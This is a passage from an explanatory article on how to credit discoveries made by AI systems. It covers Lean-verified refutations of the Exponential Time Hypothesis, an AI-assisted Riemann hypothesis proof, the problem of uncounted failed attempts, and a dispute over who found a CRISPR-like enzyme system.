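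Most of the agents' strength seems to have come from responding to results. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out, which worked much worse than letting the agents form ideas as they went along. Many of the prewritten ideas sounded sensible but failed. Agents with more freedom could test an assumption with little effort, then drop or repair the idea. The researchers did not validate these observations at full scale, but they are consistent with the human execution study, in which ideas' scores before execution were only weakly linked to their later results.

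The human comparison is tougher in Anthropic's later project on reducing bad behaviour. In 60 hours, the project's agent came close to the safety score of the released model, which the company had built through its normal development process. But the released model also had to be useful in many other ways, so its developers were not trying to improve this score alone.

### Results that a computer can check

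Mathematics avoids many of these problems because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on a random seed or a test set, and tuning can't make a false statement pass. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, and the check doesn't show who thought of the proof.

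The clearest case of a machine idea is Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that meet all the conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, and much faster methods exist. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that they all hit the same kind of wall:

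worst-case time ≥ 2^(δn) for some fixed δ > 0

If the hypothesis were true, a better algorithm could lower the constant in the exponent only as far as δ. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so as a fraction of n it shrinks towards zero, and the hypothesis is false. An invented example of such an exponent is n / log₂ n, which is about 100 for 1,000 variables, a tenth of n, and about 50,000 for a million variables, a twentieth. The running time can still grow faster than any power of n, so the result leaves the question of P versus NP open.

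An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, and the proof passes the check in Lean. Many researchers had based other results on the hypothesis, so the machine's idea succeeded where the field had expected none to. That expectation also weakens the comparison with people, because someone who believes the hypothesis will try to reduce the constant and will seldom look for an algorithm that refutes it.

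OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. People could evidently handle the mathematics once they knew that an algorithm existed and roughly how it worked. They had lacked the idea, or a reason to look for it. Still, people can be certain that a proof is correct before anyone can explain all of it. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

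### A proof with a guide

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is harder to credit to human or machine alone. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude's help and released it on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

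The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The result is therefore not in doubt, but its correctness doesn't show how much of the approach was Alpöge's. Claude alone might have found the same route, or it might have spent its time on one of the many that lead nowhere. Running Claude again without the guidance would help answer this only if the new copies knew nothing of the published proof.

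The length of the proof is a poor measure of the persistence it required. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days after the release. Since this version is more than 200 times shorter, most of the original lines were not essential to the argument.

### Why famous successes give no success rate

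These two results show that some ideas from machines, or from people working with them, succeed on problems that everyone else had failed to solve. We can't tell how often this happens, because the failed attempts are missing. A system that fails 999 times in 1,000 would still have a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts. Since a computer can reject the false proofs, the failures might waste only computing time.

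Readers need to know the number of attempts to estimate a success rate from a single reported success. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25% (a 95% interval), while one in 1,000 puts the rate below about 0.6%.

Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at nearly the same time, which suggests that a model's chance of solving this problem was not tiny. Anthropic's model had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's result became public, so it could not have copied the published proof. But this is only one problem, and it attracted attention because machines had solved it. Estimating the success rate fairly requires a list of open problems fixed in advance and a record of every attempt.

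People's failed attempts are just as poorly counted. Nobody knows how many mathematicians seriously attempted the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, or for how long. People also supplied much of what the machines used. The 3-SAT paper has 92 references, and someone working in 1999 could not have read the ones published later. Machines succeeded where people had failed, but they drew on a century of mathematics, while each person worked with a small part of it.

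### Who found the enzyme system?

In September 2026, a disagreement in biology was about who had the idea. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works full-time in ten years.

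Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

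| What may have happened | Who had the idea |
|---|---|
| The agents noticed the pattern after a general request to search | The agents, and separately the Copenhagen team |
| Anthropic's staff told them what kind of pattern to look for, and where | Anthropic's staff, at least in part |
| Information from the Copenhagen conversations reached the model or the staff | The Copenhagen team |

Anthropic's statements rule out the obvious ways the last case could have happened. The other two are compatible with everything both sides agree on, and independent discovery is plausible when two groups can search the same public databases. These two cases differ in what the agents were told to look for. Agents told to find "anything unusual near known viral genes" would have to recognise what matters themselves, whereas a description of the gene arrangement would leave them mostly with carrying out the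 search.

Researchers could use the complete instructions and logs to check when the decisive hypothesis first appeared and who wrote it. They could also give the problem to fresh agents, as in the Discovery Certification Protocol. If a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen conversations found the same system from the public databases and a general request, the result could be explained without a leak. This could show that agents can come up with the idea, but not that they did so in September.

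Neither account establishes how valuable the finding is. Anyone can check that the DNA sequences exist, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine whether they can edit genes or do anything else useful.
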